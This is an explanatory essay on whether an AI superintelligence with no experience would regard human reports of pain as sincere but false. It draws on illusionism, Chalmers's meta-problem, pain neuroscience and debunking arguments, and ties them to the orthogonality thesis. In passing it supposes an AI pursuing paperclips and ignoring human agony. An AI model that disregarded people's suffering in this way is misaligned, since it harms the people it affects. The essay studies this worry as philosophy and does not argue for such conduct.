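# Whether a superintelligence without experience would dismiss human reports of suffering

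## What is the argument, and what would it show?

Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that a machine far more intelligent than any human would discover for itself that suffering is bad, and act on that discovery. One objection is that a machine that feels nothing might conclude that suffering, as people describe it, does not exist. Suppose a person burns a hand on a hot stove and says "this is agony". The machine has a full account of how the person's brain produced those words, including which signals arrived from the hand, how they made the arm jerk back, and how they led a moment later to speech. Agony as the person describes it appears nowhere in that account, and the machine has never felt anything it could compare with the description.

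No single text sets out this whole argument. Its parts come from the philosophy of consciousness, ethics and work on the goals of AI systems. People in those fields use words like "pain" and "zombie" in more than one way.

### Pain with and without feeling

*Functional pain* is the brain state that detects harm, drives avoidance and causes people to say they hurt. The machine at the stove has a full description of this state, and that description need not mention feeling. *Phenomenal suffering* is a felt state that is awful to undergo. It belongs to *phenomenal consciousness*, or *experience*, the felt side of mental life. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher David Chalmers counts a mental state as phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Feeling pain and seeing a bright red square qualify, but a background belief that Paris is in France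 does not. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that only beings with conscious experience can suffer, which restricts the word "suffering" to the felt kind.

*Phenomenal realism* is the view that phenomenal consciousness exists. *Illusionism*, a minority view among philosophers, is that it doesn't exist but seems to, because introspection misrepresents brain states. Keith Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) compares the options for explaining consciousness to the ways someone could respond to an apparent case of psychokinesis, the moving of objects by thought. One could accept the power as real and either revise physics to fit it or explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism. Or one could deny that the power is real and look for the trick, as illusionists do with consciousness.

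Illusionists accept that the person with the burned hand is in a real mental state, but deny that the state has a felt quality. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts this with the harsher position of the Churchlands, who deny that the relevant mental states exist at all. Frankish calls a physical property "quasi-phenomenal" if introspection typically misrepresents it as a felt one, so illusionists call functional pain *quasi-phenomenal pain*.

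Many realists think illusionism can be ruled out from the start because of *acquaintance*, the direct awareness that a subject is said to have of its own experiences. As Galen Strawson puts it in *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), an essay for The New York Review of Books, "The having is the knowing." On this view, the person at the stove knows of the agony by being in it, without having to infer it from some sign.

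### The reasoner and the zombie

Here, *the reasoner* means an imagined superintelligence that has no experience. It differs from a *philosophical zombie*, an imagined being that is physically identical to a human but has no experience. A zombie that burned its hand would have the same brain activity as a human with the same burn, and would say "this is agony" as sincerely as a zombie can say anything. The reasoner need not resemble a human in body or brain. It may have no functional pain and no habit of describing inner feelings, in which case it would know talk of agony only as something that other creatures produce.

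Not everyone distinguishes the two. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, David Pearce (2020) calls an insentient digital superintelligence a "digital zombie" and comes close to describing the reasoner's position: "Sentience is literally inconceivable to a digital zombie." But Pearce draws a different conclusion, that a system unable to grasp pleasure and pain would lack general intelligence, much as if it could not grasp basic arithmetic. François Kammerer says plainly in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* that illusionists think we humans are zombies. If the reasoner came to agree with them, it would see the person at the stove as a zombie too.

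At least one researcher wants to build something like the reasoner. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Erik Hoel (2026) proposes AI architectures to which no credible theory of consciousness could apply. The extreme case is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output in a single step and so has almost no inner workings for a theory to apply to. Hoel expects such systems to behave well, because an AI that justifiably believed it was not conscious would have no welfare of its own to weigh against human welfare, and would see that it can protect "ultimate value" but never possess it. This assumes that the AI would still believe humans are conscious. Hoel's AI doubts only its own experience, whereas the reasoner asks what evidence there is for its own experience and for ours.

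### The hope at stake

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, a final goal being one that a system pursues for its own sake. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a system can have plenty of that while wanting something pointless. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, narrows the thesis to a claim about which agents can exist: highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is not too complex to work with and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. (An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay clever for long.)

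Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, disputes the thesis in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). He relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims state facts, which he thinks is about 85% likely to be true. His main example, from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays, so he would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Adelstein thinks a fully rational person would notice that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and would stop choosing this way. On his view, a system ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann should likewise notice that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and stop pursuing paperclips.

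*Hedonist convergence* is a convenient name for the claim that sufficiently intelligent systems would discover that suffering is bad and come to act on it. *Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only suffering is intrinsically bad. Something is *intrinsically bad* if it is bad in itself, not because of its effects. A burned hand may cost a cook a week's wages, which is a bad effect, but a hedonist thinks the pain would be bad even if it had no bad effects. Hedonist convergence requires that suffering is intrinsically bad and that a sufficiently intelligent system could discover this, but it doesn't require that pleasure and suffering are the only things that are intrinsically good or bad.

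Adelstein is unsure about all of this, and puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis itself at close to 50%. Adelstein mostly rejects the worry that a superintelligence might become very good at achieving its goals but no better at choosing them. Adelstein argues that instrumental skill is part of a general ability to reason, and that a system that can master calculus, or truths about what is possible and impossible, should be able to master moral truths as well. But Adelstein concedes that the worry "is maybe more plausible if [the superintelligence] is not conscious."

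Adelstein later says that the possibility of an unconscious AI could spoil the argument, but that this is not very likely, and gives three replies. An AI clever enough to destroy the world might have to be conscious. If it were not, it might still work out that pleasure is desirable without feeling any. Or it might try to become conscious, as humans might try "shmeasure" if crowds of aliens assured them that it was good. In the first reply, Adelstein questions whether such a capable AI could realistically be unconscious. In the other two, he allows that it could be, and assumes that it could learn about the value of experience without having any, by inference or by taking others' word for it.

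### The five steps

The argument against hedonist convergence denies that assumption. It runs as follows.

1. The reasoner has only outside evidence about experience: what people say and do, and what happens in their brains.
2. A topic-neutral explanation covers all of that evidence.
3. So the evidence gives the reasoner no reason to believe in phenomenal suffering.
4. The case for the intrinsic badness of suffering rests on how suffering feels.
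5. So the reasoner has no evidence that suffering is intrinsically bad.

The reasoner in step 1 can have read every memoir of illness and mapped every neuron, but it has no conscious experience of its own. Strawson's answer to someone who asks what conscious experience is, "you know what it is from your own case", therefore doesn't help it.

In step 2, a *topic-neutral explanation* (Chalmers's term) explains what people say and believe about experience without mentioning experience. An account in terms of neurons or computation would qualify. Chalmers is mainly interested in why people find consciousness puzzling, but he also counts everyday remarks such as "I am feeling pain now" among the reports to be explained. People can accept this step without being illusionists. Chalmers, for example, is a realist, but he thinks that anyone who expects physical and functional explanations of all human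 behaviour should expect them of these reports too.

Step 3 introduces the argument's scepticism. If the reasoner can explain the words "this is agony" without supposing that anyone felt agony, the supposition seems unnecessary. This step resembles the *debunking argument*, which holds that a belief is unjustified if its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no guide to the temperature, even when it happens to be right. Some people have reasoned this way about their own minds. In *Thoughts on AGI consciousness / sentience*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces the chain of causes in the brain that leads people to talk about their own "qualia" (felt qualities) and finds nothing in it that resembles qualia as we intuitively imagine them. Byrnes infers that qualia either do not exist or are not the fundamental things they seem to be.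 In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks realists in general what could justify continued confidence in consciousness once we have explained away all our intuitions about it.

Step 4 moves from knowledge to value. Kammerer states the ordinary thought: "We think pain is bad because it feels awful." Plenty of people who are not hedonists agree. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that philosophers sometimes call it "orthodoxy" that sentience is enough to make a being matter morally for its own sake, and the simple argument for that view appeals to conscious suffering. If the badness lies in the feeling, a reasoner with no evidence of the feeling has no evidence of the badness, which is step 5. Illusionists who hold that pain is bad whether or not anyone feels it would reject step 4.

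### What would follow

Hedonist convergence has two parts, discovering that suffering is bad and coming to care about it. Bostrom supports orthogonality with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which is an objection to the second part. The five steps are instead an objection to the first. Bostrom also allows that, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a superintelligence might lack some faculty needed to understand them. He does not say which faculty. In the argument from the reasoner, it is the capacity to feel.

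Even if all five steps are sound, they would not show anything about a superintelligence that does have experience. They also would not establish that illusionism is true or that suffering is not bad, because an observer can lack evidence for something real. Nor would the reasoner have to be dangerous. Its designers might have given it the final goal of preventing functional pain, and a system with that goal can protect hands from stoves without any view about intrinsic badness. But the argument would remove a fallback. Adelstein presents convergence as a reason not to abandon hope even if "alignment" fails, that is, even if designers do not manage to give an AI the goals they intended. That reason would not apply to a system without experience. Armstrong advises designers to work carefully to instil good goals because high intelligence is not enough to guarantee them, and they would have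 to do so without that fallback.

### Three ways to dismiss a report

The claim that the reasoner would "dismiss" what the burned person says could mean that it would think the person was lying or faking distress for sympathy. A reasoner with a full account of the brain would ordinarily have little reason to think this, because it could trace how the injury led to the words and would find no plan to deceive.

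The superintelligence could also take the report to be sincere but false. Georges Rey, whose view Frankish summarizes, distinguishes a weak, functional concept of pain from a strong, qualitative one. On this view, someone who says "this is agony" is in pain in the functional sense, and a doctor can rely on the report to find the injury. The person is mistaken only in also describing the state as having a felt awfulness. Frankish adds that people who come to believe that phenomenal properties are illusory remain strongly disposed to make the usual judgments about them, just as a visual illusion persists after people learn about it. So the superintelligence would not be surprised that the report is sincere or that the person stands by it under questioning.

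The reasoner could instead treat the report as irrelevant to what it does. Whether it does so depends on its goals at least as much as on its beliefs. A nursing system that regarded all talk of felt agony as mistaken might still respond to every cry, because it aims to heal injuries and cries are good signs of them. A system that fully believed in agony might ignore it if its goal were to make paperclips.

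The argument needs only the reading on which reports of suffering are sincere but false. Strictly, even this reading goes slightly beyond step 3, which leaves the reasoner with no reason to believe in phenomenal suffering but doesn't give it a reason to disbelieve in it. To conclude that the reports are false, the reasoner must also reject the existence of anything its best explanations don't need.

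### Strawson's warning

Strawson's essay, which calls the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made, ends with the closest thing in print to a warning about this. Strawson writes that if Daniel Dennett, the best-known illusionist, is right, then "no one has ever really suffered", despite the record of disease, torture and genocide. He hopes the view will not convince "some future information technologist or roboticist who has great power over our lives".

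Dennett answered in *'Magic, Illusions, and Zombies'*, an exchange in The New York Review of Books, and called the line about suffering a misrepresentation. He wrote that consciousness exists but is not what most people think it is. He compared the fear that people would stop caring about suffering to Christians' fear that society would collapse without belief in an immortal soul, and wrote, "We can handle the truth, Galen." Strawson replied that Dennett's "consciousness" is something a zombie has too.

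Both of them had humans in mind. A technologist who accepted illusionism would still sometimes burn a hand, and in that moment would find it as hard as anyone to believe that nothing awful was happening. A superintelligence without experience would have no such moments to weigh against the theory.

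## Can everything people say about pain be explained without mentioning experience?

Step 2 of the argument holds that a topic-neutral explanation covers everything the reasoner can observe about experience. No one has such an explanation yet. Philosophers have proposed parts of one, neuroscientists know a fair amount about what makes pain unpleasant, and a small program gives some human-sounding answers about its own inner states.

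### The meta-problem

The *hard problem* of consciousness is to explain why brain activity comes with experience at all. The *meta-problem*, as Chalmers defines it, is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. People say they can't see how a feeling could be a physical process, or that a full account of someone's behaviour would leave out what it is like to be that person. A solution to the meta-problem would identify what makes people say these things.

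Chalmers counts explaining what people say about consciousness among the "easy problems", his name for problems about what a system does, such as how it learns, remembers or speaks. The standard way to solve them is to find a neural or computational mechanism that produces the behaviour or ability, though this can take decades. Talking about consciousness is behaviour, so the same method should explain it.

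Someone can accept this and still think that experience affects what people do. Some dualists, for example, think that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers points out that if the mind does this by carrying out a computation, we can describe the computation without mentioning the mind, much as we can explain what a brain computes without mentioning neurons. The explanation would be incomplete, but it would still account for what people say about pain.

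Chalmers also limits what needs explaining. He thinks a person's belief about a pain depends partly on the felt pain, in which case no topic-neutral account could capture everything about the belief. So he asks only for an explanation of why people judge that there is some X that they know in a special first-person way and that is hard to explain physically. The explanation can leave open what X is, and a zombie might make the same judgment. The reasoner loses little by this restriction, because it observes only people's words and the brain events behind them.

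### How a brain state could seem like a simple quality

Chalmers reviews more than a dozen proposed mechanisms and builds the most promising account from several of them. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, agrees that several causes may act together.

The account starts with an *introspective model*, a system's representation of its own states. A robot that sees a wall will do better if it also registers that it is seeing a wall. Such a model leaves out nearly everything about how the seeing works. Philosophers call this *introspective opacity*, and David Armstrong used it in 1968 to explain why the mind seems non-physical. He compared it to a stage trick in which a cloth over a woman's head makes her look headless. The audience doesn't see a head, so it seems to them that they see she has no head. In the same way, people don't notice that their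 pain is a brain process and come to think they have noticed that it isn't.

Chalmers doubts that the opacity of introspection is enough to explain why experience seems non-physical. When one person's head blocks the view of another's, nobody sees a headless body. Many people don't know how their computers work, but they don't think the computers are non-physical. So the introspective model must also add something that makes experience seem that way.

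The philosopher Derk Pereboom suggests what that might be by analogy with colour. Vision has to mark a ripe tomato and a red car as alike in some respect, but it has no access to the physics of their surfaces. It can do this efficiently by representing both as having one simple property, redness, whether or not they really have it. Introspection also has to keep track of which mental states are alike, and it could do so by representing them as having simple qualities. Chalmers adds that the model may simplify relations as well as qualities. A person who sees a red square stands in a complicated causal relation to it, and the model may reduce that relation to "awareness" of red.

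The last part of the account is that the quality seems to be known directly. If someone asks a robot why it says there is a green object in front of it, the robot can answer that it sees one. If they ask why it says it sees one, it has no further reason to give. A system that expects reasons for its claims would naturally treat the claim that it sees a green object as basic.

But all of this applies to beliefs too. People have direct access to their belief that Canberra is in Australia and no access to how the brain stores it, yet few people find the belief mysterious in the way that pain is. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that people have a *sense of acquaintance* with their experiences and not with their beliefs. They seem to be directly aware of the pain itself and of its whole nature. He doesn't explain why a brain would produce that sense, and he admits that his account is in some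 respects closer to a description of what needs explaining than to an explanation. He also has no full answer to what he calls the resistance problem, which is to explain why hardly anyone can be persuaded that pains don't really feel like anything, when most people can be persuaded that colours are not really on the surfaces of things.

### The burned hand

Chalmers mainly discusses vision, but the same stages apply to the person at the stove. Heat above about 48°C triggers signals in nerve endings in the skin. The signals pass through the spinal cord to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to several areas of cortex. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* lists these as the somatosensory areas, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. An introspective model then represents the resulting state. The model includes the place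 (the palm) and the strength, but nothing about the thalamus. If a friend asks how the person knows that the hand hurts, the person can only answer that it does.

This would explain why someone reports a strong sensation in the palm, but not yet why they call it "agony". People can enjoy strong sensations, such as loud music.

Pain researchers draw the same distinction. They ask volunteers to rate separately how intense and how unpleasant a pain is, and some explain the difference by comparing pain to a radio, which can be loud without being bothersome. The two ratings usually rise together, but *Pain and the emotional brain* notes that they can diverge, and that pain from health conditions tends to score higher on unpleasantness.

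Some treatments change how intense pain is or how unpleasant it is, but not both. According to *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia*, hypnotic suggestions about unpleasantness alter activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, while suggestions about intensity alter activity in the primary somatosensory cortex. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes patients who had lobotomies as a last resort against chronic pain. Afterwards they still flinched, often more than before, and they said the pain was just as intense but no longer troubled them.

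People with *pain asymbolia* say that they are in pain but don't mind it. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on her body but hardly reacted when the examiners pricked, pinched or struck her. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases since then, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues studied six of these patients in 1988, and all six seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

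Gerrans proposes that the brain has to attribute a damage signal to the self before it can work out what the signal means for that self. The same cramp in the belly, for example, feels different to someone doing sit-ups than to someone who fears a miscarriage. In asymbolia, he argues, the brain never attributes the signal to the self and so never evaluates it, and the pain doesn't seem to matter. He thinks it is too simple to say that one part of the brain registers damage, another makes it distressing, and asymbolia disconnects them, because the damage in asymbolia is in the posterior insula, whereas studies usually link distress to the anterior insula.

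It is far from settled which brain regions make pain feel awful. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) tested a man they call Roger. A viral infection had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and his whole amygdala, which many researchers also link to pain. If these regions make pain feel awful, pain should have bothered Roger very little. He put a hand in ice-cold water four times and pulled it out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He rated the water "extremely unpleasant" and shouted a lot. He also understood the difference between feeling pain and being bothered by it. Asked for an example of something painful that didn't bother him, he mentioned the finger pricks he needs for his diabetes.

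Feinstein and colleagues suspect that other tissue had taken over the role of the damaged areas in the 27 years or so since Roger's illness. They also doubt much of the older evidence. The only two studies that measured pain carefully after surgery on the anterior cingulate cortex found that the pain had become more intense and more unpleasant. Yet a more recent review, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, still reports that damage there reduces the emotional side of pain and spares the sensory side. Roger is one patient, but if Gerrans is right about what the brain has to do to make pain matter, a brain with almost no insula must be able to do it some other way.

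For step 2, where this happens matters less than the fact that the brain evaluates what the signal means for the person, as well as registering how strong it is. The evaluation can change while the strength stays the same. Suppose that introspection treats the evaluation as Pereboom thinks vision treats colour. The model would then contain the result, *very bad*, but not how the brain reached it. The badness would seem to be a simple quality of the pain, and the person would call the pain awful without being able to say what the awfulness consists in. This is an extrapolation from the case of colour, and the evidence from patients supports only the claim that the evaluation is separate from the signal's strength.

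### Would zombies talk about redness?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that talk of experience is strong evidence of experience. He says a being with perfect physical knowledge would notice how much humans discuss their "qualia" and conclude that they almost certainly have them, because creatures without qualia would be very unlikely to talk that way. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that creatures without qualia would talk exactly that way. He imagines zombies that have every human ability but no experience, and tries to derive what they would say without assuming that they claim to have experience.

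Most people who glance at the phrase "PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME" report only one "the". The zombies would make the same mistake, so whatever produces their speech must receive a tidied-up version of what reaches their eyes. Alexander uses the term "reportable mind" for the part of the mind that speech can draw on.

If someone shows a zombie a rose and asks how it knows the rose is red, it can't describe the light-sensitive pigments in its eyes, because, like most humans, it has probably never heard of them. It also can't answer that its mouth just moved, because zombies can tell deliberate speech from a spasm, as humans can. It would have to say, roughly as a human would, that it received some visual information, examined it and could tell the rose was red.

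That information must be detailed, because the zombie can draw the rose with the right number of petals and the right bend in the stem. A verbal description good enough to draw from would be as long as a novella, so the information probably has a spatial layout, like a grid.

Each point in the grid must carry its colour in a form that needs no working out. Digital images store each point as a set of numbers, but a person who sees a table of such numbers for a tenth of a second has no idea what it depicts. People recognise real scenes that fast, even though the visual field contains thousands of times more points than the table. A zombie describing the grid would say that every point gives it an immediate sense of its colour, which it can't break down any further. Alexander asks how this differs from a human talking about "the mysterious redness of red".

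The derivation is persuasive until the last step, where "an immediate sense" sounds a lot like a description of experience. In topic-neutral terms, Alexander has derived only a code that the zombie can use in speech without decoding it. A creature with such a code would say that the rose is red and that it can't explain how it knows. It might not call redness mysterious, just as people don't call their beliefs about Canberra mysterious. Alexander says the argument confuses him too, and that it doesn't explain why there seems to be someone there to appreciate the colour.

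The same reasoning arguably works better for pain than for colour. A person with a hand on a stove has no time to calculate how bad things are from a list of skin temperatures. They have to register the badness immediately, without working it out, and anything registered that way will be hard to describe.

### A program that can't describe its colours

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes an attempt to build part of such an explanation in software. Luke Muehlhauser chose the theories to try, two of which came from Chalmers and Kammerer, and Buck Shlegeris wrote the code.

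The agent is a Python program. A user tells the program that it has "experienced" a colour, which is just a number from 0 to 255, and the program stores the number. When the user asks a question, the program answers it by passing a list of axioms to a theorem prover, software that works out what follows logically from a set of statements. The theorem prover has access only to the distances between the stored numbers, not to the numbers themselves.

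As a result, the agent can correctly say whether the first colour was the same as the sixth, or whether it was closer to the second than to the third. It replies "I don't know" when asked whether the fourth colour was number 20, although 20 may be stored in its memory. It concludes that each colour has some definite value, but it can't say what the value is. Muehlhauser compares this to a human who is sure that red looks a particular way but can describe it only by comparing it with orange or blue.

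The agent also gives two answers that sound more philosophical. When asked whether all agents experience a given hue the same way, it says they might or might not. Humans similarly wonder whether other people see green where they see red. Its second answer is that an agent can't be wrong about its own experiences. This answer comes from Kammerer's theory, on which people think of an illusion as a state that affects the mind just as an accurate perception would, but without the thing perceived. By that definition, an illusion of pain would affect the mind just as real pain does, which would mean being in pain, so the idea of an illusory pain is contradictory.

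Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. The one about other agents' colours follows from just the axiom that other agents find the same colours similar. The one about error follows from a definition the programmers put in, so the program shows that the definition leads to this answer, but not that a mind would come up with the definition unprompted. The agent has no body, no goals and nothing like pain. Its logic can't express a hunch, or a belief that someone holds by default and gives up after an argument, and Shlegeris thinks many human intuitions about consciousness are like that. Muehlhauser had hoped that a series of more elaborate agents would eventually leave researchers unable to name a feature of human consciousness that the software lacked. He stopped after deciding that this would take far more work than he had expected.

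### Balog's objection

Chalmers acknowledges 39 commentaries on his proposal in *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?* (2020). Katalin Balog, a physicalist, thinks that experiences are brain states, but she argues in *Disillusioned* that no topic-neutral account can fully explain why people find consciousness puzzling.

Balog argues that such an account would explain too much. Someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones might say of a bright red one, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The remark doesn't mention colour, but an explanation of it that left out colour would wrongly predict the same remark about a pink carnation. Balog thinks explanations of the puzzlement about consciousness have to mention experience for the same reason.

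To show this, Balog imagines people with what she calls "yogi concepts", which let them directly pick out certain of their own brain states, though there is nothing it is like to be in those states. The yogis would fit nearly all of Chalmers's account. Their introspective model would hide the underlying mechanisms, and they would seem to know immediately which state they were in. But they would readily admit that they had no idea what these states were, and wouldn't find them puzzling. She concludes that the missing ingredient is acquaintance, and that the words philosophers use to explain acquaintance, such as "presence" and "revelation", already describe experience. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) also takes acquaintance to be the key to the meta-problem, and finds serious mysteries there.

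This is a good objection to the account as it stands, but it may not work against every possible account. A physicist could identify the hated carnations by the wavelengths they reflect, without using the word "red". Likewise, the yogis say different things from us. If speech has physical causes, something in their brains must differ from ours, and a sufficiently detailed account could identify that difference in physical terms.

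Balog largely accepts this. She agrees that a complete physical explanation of the brain processes behind our puzzlement about consciousness is possible in principle. But she thinks it would answer a different question, because it would explain neural events and not beliefs as we ordinarily describe them. That limitation matters to someone who wants to understand why consciousness is puzzling. It may not matter to the reasoner, which is trying to find out what caused the words "this is agony", because a neural account would identify the cause.

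Her physicalism raises a different difficulty. If pain is a brain state, then an account of what that brain state does also describes what pain does, even if it never uses the word "pain". Papineau takes a similar view, and says that most philosophers of mind do too. They think consciousness exists, but that people are wrong to believe it is non-physical. They can accept step 2 and still deny that the explanation leaves out experience, which matters to whether the explanation discredits the reports.

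### What remains to be done

Scientists can trace the signal from a burn from the skin to the cortex, and they have good evidence that the brain processes the intensity and the unpleasantness of pain at least partly separately. They disagree about which tissue evaluates the pain. The idea that introspection then represents this evaluation as a simple, directly known badness is only a rough outline, and there isn't even a good outline of why people feel directly acquainted with their pain.

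Such an explanation is hard to produce mostly because people lack the knowledge and labour. Balog doubts that anyone will soon be able to identify a single thought in neural terms. Muehlhauser gave up partly because the work needed career specialists in consciousness, and partly because an explanation of even ten mechanisms would be too long for more than a few people to read. Neither shortage would hinder a superintelligence much. It could build working models of the proposed mechanisms, as Chalmers recommends, and compare their outputs with what people say. It could also trace what happens in one person's brain between touching a hot stove and saying "agony", even if the resulting explanation were long and hard to understand.

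An explanation that leaves out experience would fail if experience affected the brain in ways that followed no pattern, a possibility Chalmers leaves open for a few unusual forms of dualism. Then even a perfect model of the physical brain would sometimes mispredict what a person says, and the superintelligence would have a reason to look for something its explanation had missed.

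## If the reports can be explained that way, do they still count as evidence?

Suppose instead that the reasoner can explain the reports completely, tracing the words "this is agony" from the mouth back to the burned skin without mentioning experience. According to step 3, the reports then give it no reason to believe in phenomenal suffering. Humans can ask the same question if they set aside their own pains and consider only other people's words and brain activity.

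Chalmers sets out two arguments that would support step 3. As a realist he rejects both, though he admits to "some discomfort" about his replies.

### The debunking argument

In slightly simplified form, his debunking argument runs:

1. People's beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If beliefs have an explanation of that kind, they are not justified.
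3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The claim that such an explanation exists is close to the claim that a topic-neutral one does. Concluding that it would undermine the beliefs relies on the rule from the stuck thermometer example, that beliefs explained this way could be right only by luck.

Sceptics about religion use the same rule. If people believe in gods because human minds readily see intentions behind storms and illnesses, they would believe in gods whether or not any existed. Some philosophers apply the rule to ethics. Richard Joyce argues that our moral beliefs are unjustified because evolutionary pressures produced them. Sharon Street argues that if there were objective moral truths, evolution would have made us unreliable judges of them.

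Frankish mentions God and UFOs in his version of the argument, but he uses it only against experience understood as something non-physical. He concludes that what people say about their experience is no evidence for phenomenal realism, and that it is reasonable to regard what they say as mistaken. The second conclusion goes further than step 3.

Chalmers argues that a person's belief about their pain depends partly on the felt pain, and that acquaintance with the pain justifies the belief, whatever caused it. These replies defend the person's belief, but they don't help an outside observer, who has only the person's words and brain to go on. The person may know they are in pain, but if the observer thinks they would have said the same thing without it, the report gives the observer no evidence of the pain.

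### The coincidence argument

Chalmers's other argument is closer to the reasoner's situation because it concerns intuitions rather than beliefs. He uses "intuitions" to mean dispositions to make certain judgments and reports, which an outsider can study.

1. People's intuitions about consciousness have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and if the intuitions are also correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
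3. Their correctness would not be a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

The conclusion is that the intuitions are false, which is stronger than saying that they are unjustified. It depends on refusing to believe that they are true by enormous luck. Someone could draw a street map of a city they had never seen or heard of and get every street right, but anyone who found the map would assume that the streets were wrong or that the person had some information about the city.

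Chalmers's most useful reply applies to both arguments. It is that they use the word "independent" in more than one sense.

### Tables

A neuroscientist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the kitchen by describing activity in their visual cortex. The explanation wouldn't mention a table, and the same activity could occur in a hallucination. But if a real table reflected the light that caused the activity, the belief is well founded. A physicist could describe the whole scene, including what reflected the light, only in terms of particles. That description wouldn't mention a table either, even though some of the particles make up the table.

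Chalmers distinguishes four things that calling an explanation independent of X can mean. It can mean that the explanation doesn't mention X, that the events it describes could have happened without X, that X plays no causal role in those events, or that X neither makes up any part of those events nor consists of them.

A topic-neutral explanation, by definition, doesn't mention experience, and if zombies are possible, the events in it could also have happened without experience. But the neuroscientist's explanation of what people say about tables doesn't mention tables either, and the brain events in it could have happened without any tables. Nobody gives up believing in tables for that reason. Reports of agony would be discredited only if the agony neither caused the brain events behind them nor was part of what those events are, and a complete list of the brain events doesn't settle whether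 that is the case.

This is also why the comparison with gods is less damaging than it looks. Some believers say that a god gave humans the tendency to see intentions behind storms, so they deny that the explanation is causally independent of gods. Realists about experience can argue similarly, but they can also say that experience is part of the brain activity. Believers in gods have no equivalent reply, because nobody thinks that a god consists of the human tendency to see intentions behind storms.

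### Three places for experience

If experiences are brain states, as identity theorists think, the reasoner's account of the burned hand already includes the agony, just as the physicist's account includes the table. On this view, the agony causes the words, so the words are good evidence of it. The reasoner might not realise this, in the same way that a chemist from another planet could know everything about the H2O in a lake without knowing that it is what people call water.

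Chalmers thinks some luck is still involved if the brain processes could have occurred without experience. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, gives a counterexample. Suppose experiences are identical with particular carbon-based brain states. Silicon creatures might then perform the same computations and say the same things without having experiences. So the computations could occur without experience, but ours come with it because we are made of carbon. Pautz says this is not a miraculous coincidence, as it would be if a monkey typed a line of Shakespeare.

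Chalmers himself is drawn to the view that experience plays the causal roles in the brain that a topic-neutral explanation describes. Such an explanation is like a job description for a cashier, which lists the tasks without saying who does them. If experience plays those roles, agony really does make people say "this is agony". *Panpsychists*, who think that even the basic constituents of matter have some simple form of experience, can take this view, and so can some dualists and physicalists.

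Chalmers admits that it is far from clear how experience could play exactly the right role in producing our reports, and that it can still seem lucky that experience plays this role rather than something else. One solution would be to show that nothing else could play it. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, thinks realists don't need to show this, because it is enough if experience produces some reports, even if purely physical processes could produce others. Even if White is right, the reasoner could have a complete description of the role and still not know what plays it.

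*Epiphenomenalism* is the view that experience accompanies brain activity but has no effect on it. On this view, the brain alone produces the words "this is agony". An epiphenomenalist can say that laws of nature link each kind of brain state to a kind of experience, so the reports are reliably true. But then it seems lucky that the laws link the brain state that produces those words to agony rather than to some other experience.

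Pautz illustrates how lucky we would be, if epiphenomenalism were true, that our feelings match our behaviour. He imagines a world where everyone's brain works as ours do, but the laws pair every brain state with the same lukewarm feeling all over the body. People there would discuss paintings and complain of toothache just as we do. In another, oranges taste like rotten flesh, but people gobble them up and say they taste great. By the same reasoning, a burned hand could feel delightful to someone who snatches it away and screams. Epiphenomenalists have to explain why, in our world, painful feelings go with the brain states that make people pull away. Pautz thinks that even if the laws could not have been different, their match with behaviour would still be unexplained.

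This problem is especially serious for reports of suffering. If epiphenomenalism is true, an outsider who somehow learned that humans have experiences still could not tell from hearing "this is agony" whether the speaker was in agony or bliss. The outsider would have to assume that the laws match feelings to fitting behaviour, and nothing in the reports could support that assumption.

### Yudkowsky's miracle

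In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky (2008) used a coincidence argument against the epiphenomenalism he found in Chalmers's 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. If experience has no effects, it didn't cause Chalmers to write about experience. His zombie twin would type the same book for the same physical reasons, and would be wrong. Chalmers had replied that having experiences justifies his belief in them, and that the zombie has none. Yudkowsky answered that an inner self with no physical effects can't move the fingers on the keyboard. Whatever does move them would be writing philosophy for no good reason, and what it wrote would be true only "by a separate and additional miracle".

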